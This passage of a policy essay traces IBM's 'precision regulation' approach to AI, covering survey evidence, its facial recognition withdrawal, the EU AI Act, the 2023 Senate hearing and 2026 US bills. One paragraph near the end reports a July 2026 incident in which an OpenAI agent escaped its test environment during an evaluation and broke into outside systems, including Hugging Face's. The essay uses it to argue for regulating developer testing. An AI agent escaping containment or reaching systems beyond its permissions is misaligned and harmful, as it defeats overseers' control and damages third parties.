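These figures are very weak evidence of views on AI policy because of how Morning Consult defined the choices. It defined precision regulation as an approach that "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" and broad regulation as one that "bans the use of the entire technology". Anyone who wanted a licence for every AI developer, a general duty to test every system, or no regulation at all had no suitable answer. The question was also about technology in general and did not mention AI.

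The contrast made some sense for facial recognition, which several cities had banned. For AI as a whole it was a false choice, since neither the leaked European plans nor the White House guidance would have banned it. IBM left the definitions out of both the paper and the press release, where it reported that less than 10% of respondents supported "broad regulation of tech". Most readers would not guess that this meant a ban. In the same survey, more than 80% on both sides of the Atlantic supported protecting the privacy of consumer data, which is fairly broad regulation in the ordinary sense.

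A separate question provides better evidence. Morning Consult described each of IBM's five duties and asked whether people supported it as a proposal "to regulate artificial intelligence". The table combines those who supported each duty strongly or somewhat.

| Proposal | United States | Europe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the technology's potential for harm | 65% | 74% | 71% |
| Explain how and why the system decides | 66% | 75% | 71% |
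| Test for fairness, bias, robustness and security before and after release | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| Report that an AI system is helping to make a decision | 63% | 74% | 69% |
| Appoint an official responsible for trustworthy AI | 57% | 70% | 63% |

Every duty had majority support in both regions, and people over 55 were more supportive than those under 35. The general finding is plausible, since GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* cited evidence that most Europeans already wanted careful management of AI and a response from governments. But Morning Consult did not mention higher prices or slower products, so respondents could approve of testing without weighing these drawbacks.

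The survey also doesn't show how binding the public wanted the duties to be. People who backed testing as a way "to regulate" AI may well have imagined a law, and Morning Consult did not ask them about voluntary standards, safe harbours or spot checks. The closest it came was to ask about trust, and it found that only 38% of Americans trusted technology companies to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 56% who trusted law enforcement agencies. IBM mentioned neither figure in its paper, though its proposal would have left companies to grade the risk of their own systems.

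## Did regulating uses hold up as AI and the law changed?

Regulating AI by its use has held up fairly well for systems with a known purpose, such as loan scoring. It has worked less well for general-purpose models, which people can put to many uses the developer never chose. The European Union now has rules for both kinds of system, and the main AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would regulate models and their developers. IBM faced a version of this problem with facial recognition less than five months after it published the paper.

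### IBM leaves the facial recognition market

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress about racial justice. In the letter, reproduced in the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, Krishna announced that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" American police should use it. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called IBM's move the boldest step yet by a large technology firm against discriminatory uses.

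Seven months earlier, IBM had argued against blanket bans on facial recognition. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can stop selling a product without wanting governments to ban it, and Krishna did not ask for a ban. IBM also kept arguing for regulating uses. Later in 2020, it asked the US Department of Commerce to put the strictest export limits on the riskiest end uses and end users, according to Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology*.

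The withdrawal still doesn't fit the theory well. If only certain uses were dangerous, IBM could have kept selling the software to airports and refused to sell it to police forces. Montgomery told the Senate in 2023 that the company had considered "the risk posed by the technology" as well as the public debate about its use. A plausible explanation is that the seller of a general-purpose product has little control over how buyers use it, which is also true for sellers of general-purpose AI models.

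IBM had withdrawn only from "general purpose" facial recognition, which left it room to continue some work in the field. It would still support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a platform to match fingerprints and later faces, for immigration officials and then for the police. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, pointed out that the platform would compare one photograph with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM had called this the type of facial recognition most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling.

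IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose and could not take in video, which scanning a crowd would typically require. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International responded that no use of one-to-many matching was compatible with human rights law. IBM's defence is coherent if regulation should depend on how a technology is used, because looking up a suspect differs from watching a street. But IBM was judging the risk of its own contract, much as the 2020 paper would have let every company do.

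### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with bans on a few practices, strict duties for high-risk systems and lighter ones for the rest. In its submission on the draft, IBM said the rules rested on "the right set of principles". It also supported the bans, although its 2020 paper had not proposed any new ones.

IBM's main concern was how its own tools would be treated. The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" differently from IBM's paper. Under the Act, most of the duties fall on the provider, which is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In IBM's paper, that company would usually be called an owner, and a provider might only have supplied a tool.

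IBM gave the example of Watson Studio, a workspace where customers build models with their own data. It argued that such tools were building blocks rather than AI systems, and that suppliers of software, components and pre-trained models should not count as providers under the Act. A customer that trained a tool for a high-risk use would have to comply with the rules, and the supplier would give some help.

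IBM's 2021 amendment follows from the 2020 proposal's distinction between providers and owners, since a bank knows what its model is for and the toolkit vendor may not. But Hagemann and Leclerc had wanted everyone involved in developing a system to test it for bias. Under the amendment, the supplier of a biased pre-trained model would have had none of a provider's duties, even though the bank might be unable to fix the model.

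The table compares IBM's main requests with the law that followed.

| IBM's request in 2021 | Basis in the 2020 paper | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of tools and pre-trained models should not count as providers | Most responsibility lies with owners | Companies that adapt a system for a high-risk use become providers, but developers of general-purpose models also have duties |
| Only some hiring tools should be high-risk | Risk depends on the specific use | CV-sorting software is high-risk, with exceptions for systems that do only minor tasks |
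| Regulators should have no access to source code | Companies need not disclose source code to customers | Regulators can demand it as a last resort |
| The bodies that check compliance and write standards need more than 24 months to prepare | None | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |

The request about source code went beyond the 2020 paper, which dealt with disclosure to consumers and other businesses. Regulators can keep trade secrets, so the commercial argument for refusing them access is weaker than for refusing consumers or other businesses. IBM also argued that inspectors would not need the code to do their work.

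IBM had some good technical objections to the draft. It said nobody could comply with a requirement that data be "free of errors", or guarantee that a user would "fully understand" a system. It proposed checking data for errors according to industry standards instead.

The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on these models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one during negotiations.

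The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties do not depend on how a particular customer uses the model, so on this point the EU rejected the exemption IBM wanted. The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

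The rules on uses remain closer to IBM's approach. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, exam scoring and parts of robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), a bank that turns somebody else's system into a credit-scoring system takes on a provider's obligations. IBM had asked for clearer wording on this, but it acknowledged that the Commission's draft already had the same intention, so the result does not prove that IBM had influence. The Commission now lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

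IBM was right to doubt that two years would be enough to prepare standards and train the people who check compliance. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by 21 October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the high-risk rules when it amended the Act in 2026. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought that the EU had only gained time.

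The delay also counts against IBM's proposal, which left the definition of fairness to standards bodies such as CENELEC. Europe's rules for high-risk uses have had to wait for those bodies, while its rules for general-purpose models already apply. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for those models and instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice. IBM, which develops its own models, signed the code in 2025.

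### The wrench and the chatbot

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and six months later a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Christina Montgomery testified for IBM beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench. She wrote that people can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for those products depend mainly on their use, not on the wrench.

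Montgomery restated precision regulation in four parts:

- stricter rules for riskier uses;
- clear guidance on which uses are high-risk;
- disclosure to consumers, who should also know whether they can reach a real person;
- impact assessments for high-risk uses, including the results of bias tests.

She wanted Congress to require these assessments, while the 2020 paper had relied on standards and incentives for bias testing. She called the EU's approach "very consistent with this concept of precision regulation", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. At the time, the EU had not finished its chapter on general-purpose models.

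Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that rules on uses would be enough. She said the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she didn't see how IBM's model would distinguish between the two uses. Her time ran out before Montgomery could answer. Senator Cory Booker raised the related problem that nobody yet knew all the high-risk uses.

In her written testimony, Montgomery argued that rules on applications cover any application, including ones nobody has foreseen, and that regulating generative AI "in a vacuum" would be a serious error. This argument holds when a company turns a new technology into a product with a definite purpose. For example, if a bank replaces its statistical model with a chatbot, the rules on credit scoring still apply.

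The reply works less well for Hirono's example, because the person typing chooses a new use with every request. Election law can punish that person, but the only use the developer can assess in advance is general conversation, which doesn't sound high-risk. The wrench is also a poor comparison, because its maker cannot stop a customer from misusing it, while a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, as Altman told Hirono that OpenAI had done.

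Altman proposed licensing the most powerful models. He said the simplest threshold would be the computing power used for training, but he preferred one based on dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help create new biological agents. Krishna later rejected licensing in an essay on "smart regulation", arguing that it would raise costs, hurt open-source developers and entrench a few large companies. He also compared AI to computer chips, saying that governments regulate how chips are used but don't license their invention. This comparison only partly supports his argument, because American export controls on advanced chips also depend on how powerful the chips are.

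### Who would enforce the rules?

Altman and Marcus both supported a new agency for AI at the hearing. American Banker reported that when Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be one, she replied, "I don't think so." She later softened this and agreed with Booker that Congress should also work out what kind of tailored agency might be needed.

A week later she was firmly against a single regulator again. In *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, published in The Hill, she argued that Congress should make "every agency an AI agency". She said a new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways, take years to set up, and add to overlaps between regulators. She proposed giving existing agencies more money and expertise, with a central body that would advise them but have no power to regulate.

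This is a good argument for uses that already have a capable regulator. But at the hearing, Senator Chris Coons said existing agencies lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. It is also not obvious which agency would regulate a chatbot that people use for all kinds of tasks, since each agency covers one industry.

On 5 June 2023, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) gave senators a more complete list of IBM's positions. IBM supported enforcement by existing agencies, a way to find gaps in their powers, and federal preemption, under which a national law would override state laws on similar matters. It opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies for breaking the new rules. It saw no general need for a new AI liability system, but it did not want AI companies to have the immunity that Section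 230 gives online platforms.

These positions would leave people relying heavily on federal agencies. A rejected loan applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law, but could not sue the bank for skipping its impact assessment. If the responsible agency lost interest in enforcing the rules, a state might be unable to step in. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's retreat from disparate impact in 2026 suggests this is a realistic worry.

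### American law in 2026

Some states have passed laws that resemble parts of IBM's proposal. The Colorado AI Act was the first state law to require impact assessments and annual reviews from companies that use high-risk AI, according to Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint* (2026). Colorado postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 while legislators and the industry sought changes. As passed in 2024, it gives companies a defence if they find and correct a violation and otherwise follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable one.

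Texas included a similar protection in its 2025 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. Both protections are narrower than a general safe harbour because the company must find the problem itself. Both laws leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. IBM might have preferred this, but the resemblance is not evidence that it influenced either law.

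Other states have turned to regulating the most advanced ("frontier") models. BSA (2026) noted that New York was aligning its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act more closely with California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* described an emerging consensus that developers of these models should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing severe risks.

The White House's 2026 recommendations to Congress would stop states from regulating AI development or punishing developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to KPMG's *AI*. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on model development for three years, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that its sweeping preemption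 of state laws would make it harmful overall.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other serious proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
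- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

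Contrary to IBM's 2023 position, these proposals would regulate models, create a new regulator and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also introduce the licensing that Krishna opposed.

It is unclear from IBM's recent statements whether it has changed its mind about regulating uses rather than models. Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India and South Asia, praised India in October 2026 for regulating AI without stifling innovation (IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026)). He discussed accurate data, transparency and explainable results, and promoted IBM's software for managing them, but did not say whether governments should regulate uses or models. IBM's signature on the European code suggests that it can accept some duties for model developers. But the code is voluntary and sits under an existing law, so signing it does not show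 that IBM would ask Congress for a similar law.

### Uses or models?

The best argument for regulating uses is that many harms depend little on how powerful a model is. A bank can discriminate with a simple formula that no bill aimed at frontier models would cover. Even a thorough test of a large model before release would not reveal how a particular bank's loan officers rely on it or which applicants they turn away. Regulating uses also spares small developers from proving that a model is safe for purposes they never intended.

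The argument for regulating models is strongest where they can cause harm before customers use them. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that one of the two models involved was an internal prototype. No bank, hospital or other customer was using the agent, so a regulator would have had no use to grade. Rules that apply only at release would also have come too late, which is a reason to regulate how developers test their models.

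IBM's own reasoning supports some duties for developers. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted to assign responsibility to whoever could best prevent harm. That may be the bank when a loan decision is biased, but it is more likely to be the developer when a model can break into computers, because the developer can test the model, restrict it or decide not to release it.

Who should set the standards is a separate question. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding, government-written safety standards and mandatory independent audits because they did not trust AI companies to write their own rules. That objection also applies to IBM's plan to regulate uses, under which companies would have graded their own risks and helped write the standards.

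Congress could regulate both AI uses and frontier models. BSA, the software lobby group, supports mandatory federal safety frameworks for frontier models, with preemption limited to state laws on the same subject. It also says frontier safety is only one of the AI issues policymakers should address. A safety framework for preventing cyberattacks would not require a bank to explain why it rejected an applicant.
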